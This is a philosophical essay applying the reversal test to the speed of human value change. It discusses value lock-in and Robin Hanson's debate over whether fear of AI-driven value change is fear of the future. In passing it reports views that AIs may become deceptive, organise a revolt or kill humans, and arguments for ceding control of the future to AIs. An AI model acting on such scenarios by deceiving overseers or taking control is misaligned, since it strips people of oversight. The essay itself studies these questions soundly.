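# The reversal test applied to value drift: whether opposing both faster and slower moral change shows status quo bias

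## What the reversal test is, and what value drift is

The reversal test is a way to find out whether an objection to a change comes from a bias towards the way things are. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed it in 2006, in a debate about genetic engineering. In principle it applies to anything that comes in degrees, including how fast human values change.

A woman might fear that artificial intelligence will quickly change what people care about. Her grandchildren will grow up with AI tutors and companions, and she thinks that in thirty years most people may hold views about family, privacy or cruelty that she would find hard to recognise. But she also does not want everyone's values to stay exactly as they are today forever. She suspects that some of them are mistaken, though she could not say with any confidence which ones. She also knows that if the values of 1800 had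 never changed, it might still be legal for British merchants to ship enslaved people across the Atlantic.

She opposes both faster change and no change, so she seems to want change at roughly the present pace. Nobody chose that pace, and it would be lucky if it happened to be the best one. She may have a good reason for preferring it, or she may just be used to it.

Status quo bias means preferring the present state of affairs because it is the present one, for example just because one is used to it, without a reason that supports it. A person who has such a reason is not biased, even if she defends exactly what she grew up with.

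### Raising and lowering intelligence

Bostrom and Ord (2006) argued in *The Reversal Test* that nobody can rigorously predict the long-run consequences of any large reform, and that even someone who knew them all might struggle to tell whether they were good on balance. People therefore rely on intuition, and any bias in their intuition will also bias their verdict. Bostrom and Ord had reason to suspect a bias towards the status quo, because experiments had found that more people favour an option when told it is the existing arrangement.

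They allowed that someone may grow fond of a thing because it is hers without necessarily being irrational. But a person who judges whether a change would be good for society is making a claim about consequences, and her own fondness for the present does not make that claim true. Other people's attachment to the present does count among the consequences, although she can misjudge its strength.

Their main example is a medically safe and affordable technique for raising human intelligence. Many people expect the results to be bad overall, because cleverer people might bore more easily, compete harder or invent worse weapons, and inequality would grow if only the rich could pay. Defenders of the technique find these worries puzzling, given that almost everyone approves of education, and they suspect the critics of a bias against the new. The critics can reply that the defenders are biased towards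 the new, so accusations of bias alone don't settle the dispute.

Bostrom and Ord respond by asking the critics whether it would be good to lower everyone's intelligence a little by an equally safe method. Most critics will say no. If so, they think both more and less intelligence would be worse, which makes the present level, in their view, a local optimum, a setting from which any small change makes things worse.

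Some notation makes it clearer how strong that belief is. Let λ be the level of intelligence and G(λ) be how good the consequences are for society at that level. The present level λ₀ is a local optimum if G(λ₀ + ε) and G(λ₀ − ε) are both lower than G(λ₀) for every small step ε. This holds only at a peak, because wherever G slopes, a small step uphill improves the consequences. A curve over a wide range of levels will typically have a few peaks and many points on slopes, so a level picked without regard to G will almost certainly lie on a slope. Since intelligence could have settled at any of a wide range of levels, it is unlikely, without a special reason to think otherwise, that it settled on a peak.

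Normally, the person who proposes a change has to make the case for it. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the burden of proof moves to the critics once they have rejected change in both directions, because it is improbable that no change to the parameter would improve the situation. The critics must then explain why no change would help, and if they cannot, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

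The reversal test only gives reason to suspect status quo bias. A critic who fails to answer it may still be correct, and the failure does not by itself establish that the change would be good. The test also assumes that nothing has steered the parameter towards a local optimum. The thermostat in a comfortable room is at a local optimum because somebody adjusted it until the room felt right. Often the whole dispute is about whether anything comparable has happened to the parameter in question.

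In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord concede that the test gives a less definite result when the proposed change is very large, since a wide interval is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. The woman in the opening example has rejected a great acceleration and a complete halt, which so far commits her only to the plausible view that the best pace lies somewhere between them. The test is a stronger challenge to her position if she also rejects slightly faster and slightly slower change.

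### How to meet the burden

One way to answer the test is to accept the opposite change. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should stay open to children they did not design. He also seems to think parents already have too much influence over their children. Because he wants that influence reduced, he doesn't have to explain why its current level would be a local optimum.

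In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the US President's Council on Bioethics expressed many doubts about extending the healthy human lifespan. It also asked whether, if too long a life loses some of its worth, people should give back part of the past century's gains. The council said that it would not favour shorter lives and did not regard the present lifespan as ideal. Bostrom and Ord object that anyone who thinks both longer and shorter lives would be worse needs to argue for that, and the council did not.

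The other response is to defend the present level. Bostrom and Ord discuss four kinds of reason for keeping it:

- Evolutionary adaptation: natural selection may already have brought a biological trait to about its best level.
- Transition costs: moving to a better level may cost more than the improvement is worth.
- Risk: the possible losses from a change may outweigh the possible gains, even if the present level is probably not the best.
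- Effects on particular persons: a change might benefit only new or different people, and on some views of ethics that gives those alive now no reason to make it.

Only the argument from evolution gives a reason to think the parameter is already at a peak. Bostrom and Ord say it works when the trait does the same job today as it did in the Pleistocene, its drawbacks have not changed, selection had time to find the best level, and what helped people reproduce also makes their lives go well. The ratio of heart size to body size may meet all these conditions, but they argue that intelligence does not. Modern life requires a lot of literacy and abstract reasoning, there is enough food to feed a larger brain, and reproductive success was never the same thing as a good life.

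For the remaining reasons, someone might decline to move even if a better level exists. The United States keeps its customary units of measurement, although few people doubt that the metric system is superior, because switching would be expensive. For intelligence, Bostrom and Ord reply that schools might have to rewrite their curricula once, but the benefits would be permanent. They add that uncertainty alone favours neither side. Risk is a reason against a change only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains, and gains are harder to picture in advance. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to raise its intelligence to the modern human level. No member could have foreseen poetry or humour. Bostrom and Ord also grant that a drastic enhancement might turn someone into a different person, but they note that growing up changes a child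 profoundly too, and nobody thinks it bad for the child.

These replies are about intelligence. For other parameters, the same reasons can justify opposing change in both directions. Bostrom and Ord give the example of a proposal to make everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people's current heights, and being taller brings no obvious benefit if everyone else is taller too. A person can therefore oppose making the population either taller or shorter without being biased.

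Some philosophers think Bostrom and Ord claimed too much for the test. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that they overlooked another way to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they supposed. Janhonen (2023), in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, questions the test's aim, because a preference for the established state of affairs may contain some wisdom. Bostrom and Ord themselves acknowledge that the test is limited to consequences. It cannot settle the objection that a change would violate a duty or a right, whatever good it did.

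### The double reversal test

Transition costs and risk are hard to estimate, and a person with status quo bias tends to overestimate them. Bostrom and Ord therefore added a second version of the test, the double reversal test, which they explain with a story about poisoned water.

Suppose a chemical gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage in the whole population. No one can remove it, and there is no other source of water. Scientists have recently developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Surely people should take it, which would keep intelligence where it was.

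Many years later the chemical is about to disappear. The damage will heal, the therapy will go on working, and everyone will gradually become more intelligent than people were before the accident. It seems absurd for the authorities to prevent this, say by pouring fresh poison into the water. But if it is right to let intelligence rise, then people have accepted the same outcome that the therapy would have produced without the poison. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong but rebuttable case for taking the therapy in the ordinary world too.

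The story separates two things that people may mean by the status quo. One is the present level of the parameter, which people preserve by taking the therapy. The other is whatever happens if no one intervenes, which they preserve by leaving the water alone once the poison clears. The two usually coincide in everyday life, so it is hard to tell which one a person is attached to, or whether they have a reason for either attachment.

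The story also accounts for the disruption and risks of enhancement. When the poison clears, schools and tax codes have to adjust to a cleverer population, just as they would after a deliberate enhancement, and the long-run dangers are the same. Someone who is content to let the poison clear has judged both acceptable. The test can also support keeping things as they are, as the height example again shows. If average height were about to fall, people might reasonably take growth hormone to prevent it, and just as reasonably stop when the cause of the fall went away.

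How much the argument proves depends on how alike the two situations are. Bostrom and Ord consider whether people in the poisoned world would have got used to the therapy before its effects showed, and they doubt that this could matter enough. Perhaps a more serious difference is that by the time the poison clears, people have lived with the therapy for years and know a good deal about its side effects, whereas people deciding whether to take it for the first time do not. Bostrom and Ord remove this difference by assuming that the therapy is safe, but real proposals seldom come with such a guarantee.

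### Value drift, moral progress and value lock-in

One of Bostrom and Ord's last examples comes close to the question of how fast values change, which they do not discuss. Some critics of genetic selection object that it would give the living too much control over future generations. Bostrom and Ord ask whether the living should then have less control than they do now, since parents already shape the next generation through their choice of partner, the timing of pregnancy and how they raise their children. Upbringing is also one of the main ways people pass on their values, though it does not copy them exactly.

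Value drift is change over time in what people, or their successors, care about. The successors may be grandchildren or AI systems that take over decisions people used to make. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?* reports that the term is used both for any change in values and for a person's gradual loss of interest in helping others. The narrower use defines drift as a loss, so nobody needs a reversal test to decide whether to welcome it. In the broader sense, drift may be improvement, decay or neither. The rate of value change is how far a population's values move in a given time, regardless of direction.

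Attitudes to slavery are the standard example of value drift. Aristotle held that some people are slaves by nature. Hardly anyone now believes this, and most people find it repugnant. Calling this change moral progress adds the claim that it was an improvement by some stated standard. Few would hesitate to call it that, and *Slavery, Carbon, and Moral Progress* (2017) uses the British abolition of the Atlantic slave trade as its example of past progress. The Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021) distinguishes progress that consists in changed moral attitudes, sometimes called narrow, from wide progress, which includes gains such as lower child mortality that need not come from any change in attitude. Only narrow progress is a kind of value drift. The same article warns that agreement on examples does not show which moral standard to apply. This is a bigger problem for future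 changes, where there are no agreed examples.

One candidate is the standard of the people whose values changed. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, describes a traditional view that Aristotle would come to agree that slavery is wrong if someone could sit down with him and explain why. On this view, if he had stopped later generations from abolishing it, he would have made a mistake by his own standards. If that is true, abolition was progress even by a standard Aristotle could accept. A change he would still reject after hearing every argument would not be progress by that standard, and history may contain plenty of those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an emerging consensus among philosophers that progress is possible but local and does not run in a straight line.

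Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values stays in force for a very long time and nobody can correct it. A rate of change of zero is not enough for lock-in, because values might stand still for a decade and then move again. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, shows that the idea is hard to define. Rulers who could change their minds but never will are a central case of what people fear, although strictly speaking nothing prevents them from changing course. The essay prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before a global value lock-in, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller range, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. On this definition,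 lock-in comes in degrees, and a society may keep changing in many other respects afterwards.

Forethought argues that people who wanted to make values permanent have until now lacked the means, because they died and could not determine what the next generation would care about. AI could provide the means. For instance, a government might have an AI system enforce a constitution and keep copies of the original system to check that its successors had not strayed. Forethought adds that the shift from an open future to a settled one could be quite sudden. So someone who fears both fast change and a freeze is not necessarily confused, since values might change fast and then stop changing.

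Some writers hold that the change in values people fear from AI is ordinary human drift made faster. The economist Robin Hanson (2023), in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, argues that human descendants would soon have had very different values even without AI. If he is right, someone who is alarmed by AI but not by the drift of human culture needs to explain why the two cases differ. Carlsmith takes the comparison seriously but concludes that if human drift on its own would lead to a future that people today would find worthless even after full reflection, they have reason to steer that drift too. He adds that steering it does not require locking in present values, because people can try to avoid a terrible outcome and still leave room for changes they would endorse on reflection.

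## How the test is put to the speed of value change

Bostrom and Ord expected their test to be more useful for some parameters than for others. Nobody appears to have published an application to value drift by name, so anyone applying it there has to work from the test's general form.

### Stating the question

Let r be the rate of value change. One crude measure would be how many of a hundred moral questions the majority changes its mind about in a decade. Let r₀ be the present rate, and let W(r) be how good things turn out for a society whose values change at rate r. Nobody knows where those values will go, so W(r) has to be an average over the directions they might take, weighted by likelihood.

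Someone who thinks it would be worse if values changed faster than they do now can apply the test by considering whether slightly slower change would also be worse, and then whether no change at all would be. If she thinks both would be worse, she believes the present rate is a local optimum, and she needs a reason to think so. The rate depends on things like how long people live, who teaches their children and how many strangers they meet, and hardly anyone arranged these with the pace of moral change in mind.

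The result of the test can depend on how far from r₀ the alternatives she considers are. Suppose, for illustration, that W(r) = r(10 − r) and the present rate is 3. The present rate then scores 21, while a freeze scores 0 and a rate of 8 scores 16, so she is right to reject both. But a rate of 4 scores 24, so she would still be wrong to want to keep the present rate.

Slower change is also a practical possibility. AI could slow value drift, although people usually worry that it will speed it up. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which a person relies on an AI assistant that acts on a picture of that person's values. When circumstances change abruptly, the person's values have to adapt, and an assistant with an outdated picture slows this down. The more strongly the assistant is aligned with the old values, the longer the recovery takes,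 but the harm is much smaller if it updates its picture quickly. Real users may behave differently from the model, but the result is some reason not to assume that AI can only speed up value change.

### Four patterns of answers

People can answer these questions in several ways, most of which do not expose them to the charge of status quo bias.

| Pattern | Faster change | Slower change | A freeze | What the answers imply | Burden of proof under the test? |
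|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Bad | Good | Good or bad | Values now change too fast | No |
| Keep the pace | Bad | Bad | Bad | The present rate is about the best | Yes |
| Speed up | Good | Usually bad | Bad | Values now change too slowly | No |
| Judge by source | Bad if AI drives it, acceptable if people do | Left open | Left open | Something other than speed makes the difference | No |

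Only someone who wants to keep the present rate of value change, r₀, has to explain why it happens to be better than both faster and slower rates. Someone who wants slower change thinks r₀ could be improved by moving in one direction, which is true of most rates. She still needs arguments for her view. She may also oppose a freeze, in which case she thinks the best rate is somewhere between zero and r₀. The same reasoning applies to someone who wants faster change. A person who doesn't know whether slower change would be better has no special burden either, because she hasn't rejected it.

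A defender of the present pace of value change has to explain why the harms of faster and slower change balance near that pace. Naming one harm of each isn't enough, because she could do that at almost any pace.

Someone who opposes both faster and slower moral change can sometimes give a good reason for it. Bostrom and Ord note an exception to their own argument: if someone is exactly as well off as the average, making him either better or worse off increases inequality. Something similar may hold for the pace of one group within a larger society. If a town starts with the same values as its neighbours, and everyone else's values keep changing together at the present rate, the town's values will diverge from theirs whether it changes faster or slower. To preserve mutual understanding, the town does best to change at the same rate. This is a reason for one town to match the others, but it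 doesn't show that the pace they share is a good one.

In a guest post for Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, and that this would be much better than locking in current values. This position comes close to the "speed up" pattern. But it favours change through reflection, which might be fast or slow, so it also has something in common with judging change by its source.

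People who judge value change by its source are often the hardest to classify. Suppose a man would accept a large shift in attitudes to marriage over twenty years if it came from people talking to one another, but not if it came from AI companions. The rate is the same in both cases, so he must think that W depends on something besides r, such as who causes the change or whether it involves manipulation. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, takes a similar position, arguing that AI systems should neither cause value change illegitimately nor forestall legitimate change. Both objections are to illegitimate influence, though together they may look like opposition to both faster and slower change.

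One can still apply the reversal test to him on AI's influence rather than on speed. If he thinks AI should not have more influence on people's values than it has now, one can ask whether it should have less. He also needs to explain why the source of influence matters. Bostrom and Ord speculate that the common preference for what is natural comes partly from status quo bias, and he may accept human influence mainly because he has always lived with it.

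### Present values and the present pace

People who want to preserve the status quo may mean present values or the present rate of change, but they cannot preserve both. If a society changes its answers to two of every hundred moral questions each decade, it will have changed twenty after a century, assuming that none changes twice. To keep all hundred answers, it would have to cut the rate of change to zero.

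This means the test can miss status quo bias. Imagine a man who believes that his generation got everything right only because it is his. He opposes faster change, welcomes slower change, and would most like a freeze. Because he doesn't oppose change in both directions, the test places no burden on him, although he is about as biased towards the status quo as a person can be. The test can only reveal an unsupported attachment to the present rate of change, and his attachment is to present values.

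To detect his bias, one would have to apply the test to the values themselves. That works for a single value that comes in degrees. If he thinks people should not give animal suffering more weight than they do now, one can ask whether they should give it less, and if he says no, why today's weight is about right. This is much harder for values as a whole, because they can change in many ways at once and there is no single opposite direction.

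### When the present pace is itself changing

In a podcast interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 235*), Hanson said that people now eagerly change their values about work, family, death and international relations, and that values certainly change much faster than they used to. He added that such changes typically end a fight between factions, and that the winners then have stories about why everyone should be pleased with the result. An interview is weak evidence about the speed of change over centuries, but if he is right, each generation means a different speed by "the present pace".

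If the rate of value change rises on its own, a society that does nothing will get faster change, and a society that wants to keep r at r₀ will have to slow it down. Someone who favors leaving things as they are therefore needs to decide whether she wants to preserve the current rate or the upward trend.

It is also harder to believe that the current speed of value change happens to be the best one when that speed has changed over time. Suppose a woman in 1960 thought that values were changing at about the right speed, and her granddaughter thinks the same today, although the speed has doubled. If there is one best speed, at most one of them can be right. Both could be right if the best speed has doubled too, perhaps because new technology raises moral questions more often and values need to change faster to keep up, but the granddaughter would have to argue for that. Without such an argument,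 it seems more likely that each woman got used to the speed she grew up with.

### Slower change is not a freeze

The rate of value change cannot fall below zero, because it measures speed regardless of direction. A society that went back to the values of 1800 would be changing quickly, in a direction that most people alive today would deplore. The opposite of faster change is slower change, and someone who says she doesn't want society to go backwards hasn't said whether she would welcome slower change.

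Suppose that at the present rate a society would take twenty years to turn against some cruel practice. At half the rate it would take forty, and the victims might suffer terrible harm in the extra twenty years. Under a permanent freeze the practice would never end. A society that slows down can also later decide to speed up again, but one that has locked in its values cannot. So W might drop sharply at zero even if it is higher at half the present rate than at the present rate. Someone can therefore consistently reject a freeze and welcome slower change.

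Hardly any critics of faster value change want values to stop changing, but a defender of faster change cannot conclude from this that they want the present pace.

A slowdown might turn into a freeze, though, without anybody choosing one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* presents a model in which a person's values and the assistant's picture of them can go stale together. The assistant still seems to fit, so the person has little reason to stop using it, and the paper warns that this may lead to value lock-in. If slowdowns often become freezes in this way, people have a reason to oppose them that doesn't depend on being used to the present rate.

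### Longer lives and the double reversal test

The double reversal test needs an outside event that shifts the rate of value change. For example, suppose doctors discover a safe treatment that keeps people healthy until they are 120. Values change partly because older people die and younger people with different views take their place, so longer lives would slow value change. If the old rate is 100, suppose the new rate is 70.

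A government could restore the old speed by asking all adults to spend a few weeks every year debating moral questions with people of other ages. Suppose this adds 30 to the rate, and the debates become a custom that continues unless somebody ends it. Someone who thinks it would not be good to introduce the debates either accepts slower change or objects to any attempt to steer the pace. Either way, she is not committed to keeping the rate at 100.

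Suppose she says yes. A century later the treatment stops working and lifespans fall back to their old length. Generations again replace one another at the old speed while the debates continue, so the rate climbs to 130. Would it be good to end the debates? If she would let them continue, she has accepted a rate of 130, and there is a strong but rebuttable case for introducing the debates now, at present lifespans. If she would end them, she prefers 100 both times, much as Bostrom and Ord think people might reasonably prefer their present height. That preference is consistent, but she still has to explain what is good about 100.

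This argument is weaker than the one about poisoned water, which relies on the strong reaction that putting the poison back would be absurd. Bostrom and Ord expect a similar reaction when they apply the test to lifespan. If people had slowed ageing to offset some environmental harm, they would hardly take up heavy smoking once the harm had passed, just to keep lifespans as they were. But ending a programme of debates wouldn't be absurd, and sensible people might do it to save money.

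She may also want to keep the debates because she likes people to reason together. If the government had used propaganda to restore the old speed, she might be eager to stop it, even though the rate would be 130 either way. Her answer would then reflect the way she wants values to change, and we would learn little from it about the speed she prefers.

It also matters who decides, because after a century of debates the programme will have partly shaped people's values, and they will probably approve of it. The poison story doesn't have this problem, at least if the therapy changes how well people think without changing what they care about. It seems better to put both questions to someone living now, who can answer them by the same standard.

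The example also works in the opposite direction. Suppose AI raises the rate from 100 to 130, and people bring it back to 100 by limiting the hours children spend with AI companions. Later AI's influence fades for some other reason, and the limit now holds the rate at 70. If she would keep the limit, there is a case for slowing value change today. If she would also have kept the debates, there is a case for speeding it up. To accept both, she would have to believe that the present pace is worse than both a slower and a faster one, which is as unlikely a coincidence as its being better than both. A more plausible explanation for her choices is that she dislikes undoing things.

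Bostrom and Ord also imagine repeating the poison story many times. After each poisoning people take another therapy, and when the poison clears they are more intelligent than before. They ask whether people should have refused at any point. With value change they probably should have, because after enough rounds values would change so fast that nobody could rely on a spouse or a judge to care next year about what they care about now. So values can change too fast, but this doesn't help us choose between rates of 100 and 130.

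### Clarke's and Weidemann's criticisms

Clarke argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify how they characterise the reversal test and clarify the burden of proof it imposes. He is writing about the debate over cognitive enhancement, but the test also needs both kinds of change when it is applied to value drift.

The reversal test's questions need more care when they concern the speed of value change than when they concern intelligence. The questioner should specify which years define the current speed, and hold the causes and direction of change fixed. She can then ask about slightly faster and slightly slower change, and treat stopping change permanently as a separate question.

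Bostrom and Ord describe the burden of proof in two ways. In one place, critics must explain why changing the parameter cannot improve matters. In another, they must give a reason to think that it is at a local optimum. A critic can meet the first burden without meeting the second. Suppose a woman thinks that slower value change would be better, but that every available way to slow it down involves censorship that would do more harm than good. She can explain why nobody should try to change the rate, although she doesn't think the present rate is the best one.

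Bostrom and Ord wrote that they knew of no arguments beyond their own four that could meet the burden for intelligence. If Clarke is right that they missed one, someone who defends the present pace of value change may still have a good reply even if all four fail, so people should be slower to diagnose status quo bias.

Clarke's claim that the test has a narrower range of useful applications is perhaps the most serious for value drift. No one can speed up or slow down value change without changing other things too. A government that wanted to slow it might change what schools teach or how many people immigrate, and either would have effects unrelated to the pace of moral change. A low rate can also mean that circumstances are stable, or that people have stopped responding to new arguments. Someone who welcomes the first but dreads the second has no single answer to whether a lower rate would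 be good. The test is easier to apply to a specific proposal. For instance, one can ask people who oppose a stricter limit on children's use of AI companions whether they would welcome a looser one.

In his 2009 chapter *Towards a Heuristic for Nanoethics*, Christian Weidemann accepted that the double reversal test is sometimes useful but warned that it can confuse the issue. In much of the debate about enhancement, the practical question may be how the drawbacks of the transition compare with the benefits. A person's answer to the test already takes account of those drawbacks, but we can't tell from it how she weighed them.

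Bostrom and Ord's reply that transition costs come only once is less convincing when the test is applied to a rate rather than a level. Faster value change might carry a one-off cost, such as reorganising courts so they could revise old precedents more often, but other costs would recur for as long as the rate stayed high. In every generation, laws and professional codes would go out of date sooner, and parents would find it harder to understand their children.

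Two people might both keep the debates going at a rate of 130, one because she thinks these recurring costs are small, the other because she thinks they are large but expects great moral gains. To learn which view someone holds, one has to ask her about the costs directly.

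## The view that fear of faster value change is fear of change

Robin Hanson thinks that most people who fear what AI will do to human values would fear any large change in values if they could see it coming. Someone applying the reversal test would ask these people whether slower change would be better. Hanson instead asks whether they would mind the same change if human descendants brought it about without AI. If they would not mind, he suspects that they dislike AI for being different, or that AI has merely made a strange future easier to picture.

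Hanson has argued along these lines since at least 2012. The philosopher David Chalmers expected conflicts between more and less capable minds, and Hanson replied in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012) that such conflicts are common between generations. He made the same point that year in a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, which warned that very capable machines might destroy what people value unless somebody programmed them to preserve it. Hanson quoted the warning with "descendants" in place of "machines" and "AI". He thought the concern still applied, because what matters is that descendants may be more powerful than we are and want different things.

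### A stricter standard for AI

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he assumes that humans can adopt very different cultures, and that over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy. He expects technology and the economy to change more than fifty times faster within a century or so, so he expects our descendants to have very different values soon, even without AI.

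This argument depends heavily on the forecast of a fiftyfold acceleration. If AI would cause most of that acceleration, then human values would drift much more slowly without AI, and AI would make a difference to the speed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Hanson that he found it hard to imagine technology advancing for long without moving towards AI. The remark appears in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, where the game designer Frank Lantz retells several of Hanson's recorded conversations. Lantz warns that he compressed and paraphrased them, so the wording is mostly his.

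In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson told the AI researcher Katja Grace that people had changed their values about gender, family, work and religion. She suggested that only instrumental values had changed much, while core values, such as wanting to be happy, had not. Hanson answered that people in the ancient world cared much less about happiness than we do. He also asked how abstractly she wanted to describe her values. Someone may want a particular song to survive, or hip hop, or music, or just some difficult activity that allows for skill. The more abstract the description, the less has changed, and Hanson said he knew of no principle for choosing where to stop. But without one, it is also hard for him to say that values have changed a great deal.

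The next step in the argument is that people accept value change in their own families. Hanson observes in his comment that parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success, and that most of us are revolted by the idea of children trained so thoroughly that they can't question their upbringing. Yet many people want a guarantee that AI systems will keep the values we give them. According to Lantz, Hanson told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that people demand far more conformity from AIs than from their grandchildren. Mowshowitz agreed that he did, and thought he was right to. He would also be upset if his grandchildren differed from him as much as he expects AIs to.

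Hanson concludes that the double standard comes mostly from partiality towards one's own kind. His Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) calls this "othering", and adds that part of it is simple fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AIs will be like. As some evidence, he reports in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that the people he talked to who felt most partial to humans also tended to expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and good at organising a revolt, and to expect human values to change slowly. He thinks it would be puzzling for these opinions to occur together unless partiality caused them all.

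A less puzzling explanation is that people's beliefs about AI cause their partiality. Someone who believes that training gives engineers little control over the goals an AI system ends up with will expect AIs to be less trustworthy than humans in several ways at once, and may feel partial to humans as a result. Hanson grants that the causation can run in both directions. His evidence is his own impression of a series of conversations, and he didn't measure anyone's partiality separately from their beliefs about AI.

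### Are AIs our descendants?

Hanson also has a theory of why partiality against AI is a mistake. Evolution favours people who promote their own family or region, because those groups share more of their genes and habits. He thinks our minds overgeneralise from such cases and favour whatever resembles us, even though favouring our own generation over later ones doesn't pass on genes or habits.

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), also for Quillette, he compares holding AI back to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because settlers in space might one day outnumber those who stayed. No settlers exist yet, so the ban would only hold back the descendants of people on Earth. He counts AIs as descendants too, because humans have passed on most of their behaviour through culture for thousands of years, and engineers are now giving AIs our habits of friendship, law, music and laughter.

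The writer who reposted the 2012 comment online replied that one could also call a nuclear weapon design our child, but nobody would treat it like one. Hanson needs to show that AIs resemble descendants in the ways that matter. Aaronson objected, in Lantz's paraphrase, that evolution doesn't determine which partialities people should have. This seems right, because a woman who decides to have no children does badly by the standard of natural selection but hasn't made a moral mistake.

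In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett defends a similar view without appealing to evolution. He argues that privileging human values over those of AIs is largely arbitrary from an impartial moral perspective. He expects AIs to think much as we do in many respects. He would let them have some control of the future even if they didn't share his exact values, just as he would with human children.

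### Whether the case against AI proves too much

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, applied the same comparison to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In his paraphrase, they argue that how a mind was trained or evolved tells you little about what it will want in new circumstances. Hardly anyone could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. They conclude that we can't predict what today's AIs will want once they are powerful, and that most of the things they might want would lead them to kill us. They add that the AIs that replace us will probably have little of value in their lives, because joy and other valuable states of mind are rare among possible minds.

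Hanson replies that this argument would also apply to human descendants, who change through selection and training too. If we divide all future people into a small group called "us" and a large one called "them", we can't predict what they will want either. The same reasoning would then imply that they will kill us and that nobody in either group will be happy. Hanson finds this absurd, so he looks for the faulty premise. He suggests that joy may be common, that training may tell us something about later wants, and that people may have a long time to notice how AIs behave and reward or discourage that behavior, so the first attempt need not settle everything.

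A reader of Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, answered with a comparison to engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce a working engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin it, but a knowledgeable engineer can improve the design. Likewise, people who love fun can deliberately make other people who love fun, and the warning applies only when nobody is directing the change.

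This reply works if humans have been deliberately guiding how their values change. Hanson thinks they mostly haven't, and that arguments have had only a modest influence. If he is right, human values have gone through thousands of years of unplanned change, and most people think they still work. So either unplanned change is less destructive than the reader supposes, or something else has kept human values within bounds. If that was human biology, it might not do the same for AIs, whose values could fall outside the human range.

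Hanson sees less difference in pliability between humans and AIs than his critics do, because culture makes humans quite pliable too. In the comments on another Overcoming Bias post, he clarified that he was questioning only how pliable humans are relative to AIs, and had not said that value drift doesn't matter.

### Clock time and lived time

Some people Hanson spoke to accepted all this but said AI was different because it would change faster. He answers in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that human culture should also change pretty fast. He adds that he isn't sure why he should care about clock time rather than the number of events the creatures concerned live through.

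Economic growth gives a rough way to picture this. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson says that the world economy now doubles about every 15 years, and that a few hundred years ago doubling took about 1,000 years. If values change in step with the economy, ten doublings bring the same amount of value change however long they take. Ten doublings would have taken 10,000 years at the old pace, but would take 150 years at today's pace and three years at fifty times today's pace. Hanson asks why the same change should be any worse if it happens in three years.

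One answer is that humans would not live fifty times faster. If the change takes three years, a woman has to live among people or AIs who disagree with her and have more power than she does, whereas if it takes 150 years, her distant descendants come to disagree with her long after she has died. Hanson himself gave this reason in 2012, when he argued that faster change creates more conflict between generations because lifespans have not shortened to match. The number of events may be the right measure for an AI that thinks very fast, but calendar time is a better measure for humans, who still need about as long as earlier generations did to change their minds or learn a new trade.

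According to Lantz, Aaronson gave another answer. He thought people could accept a one percent change each generation, even if the eventual result was very different, but that an abrupt takeover would leave them much less chance to influence what replaced them.

### Who loses from faster drift

Hanson has conceded that faster change makes value drift worse for people with intermediate discount rates. A discount rate is the rate at which someone gives future benefits less weight the further off they are. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that someone can discount the future without thinking future people matter less, for instance because humanity may go extinct first. The post also counts value drift as a reason to discount, but keeping drift and discounting separate is clearer here.

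This illustrative model is not Hanson's. Suppose that agreement with present values decays at a constant rate r, so that after t years a fraction e^(−rt) of it remains. A woman values each future year in proportion to that agreement and discounts the future at a rate d. If values never drifted, the whole future would be worth 1/d to her, the sum of e^(−dt) over all future time. With drift it is worth 1/(r + d), so she loses a share r/(r + d) of its value.

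| Discount rate d | Share lost if r is 1% a year | Share lost if r is 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 67% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 3.8% |

A very patient person loses nearly everything at either speed, because most of the future she cares about comes after present values have faded, while a very impatient person loses little because she hardly cares about the years in which the drift would show. Doubling the speed adds most to the loss when the discount rate d is about 1.4 times the original drift rate r, where it raises the share lost from 41% to 59%. So in this model, an intermediate discount rate is about as large as the drift rate.

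The patient person may still have a reason to care about speed. She keeps 1.0% of the value at the slower rate and 0.5% at the faster one, so doubling the speed halves what she has left. If she thinks drift is unavoidable, this is a large loss. It looks small only when compared with a future in which values never drift. But if Grace is right that some core of human values doesn't change, a patient person keeps that core at either speed, and the speed matters much less to her.

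Hanson also thinks that altruistic discount rates should rise and fall with the actual rate of change. If r and d both double, r/(r + d) stays the same, so faster drift doesn't increase the share anyone loses. Some reasons for discounting may well vary with the rate of change, such as the risk that a new technology causes a disaster, but others, such as the risk of an asteroid impact, don't depend on how fast people change their minds.

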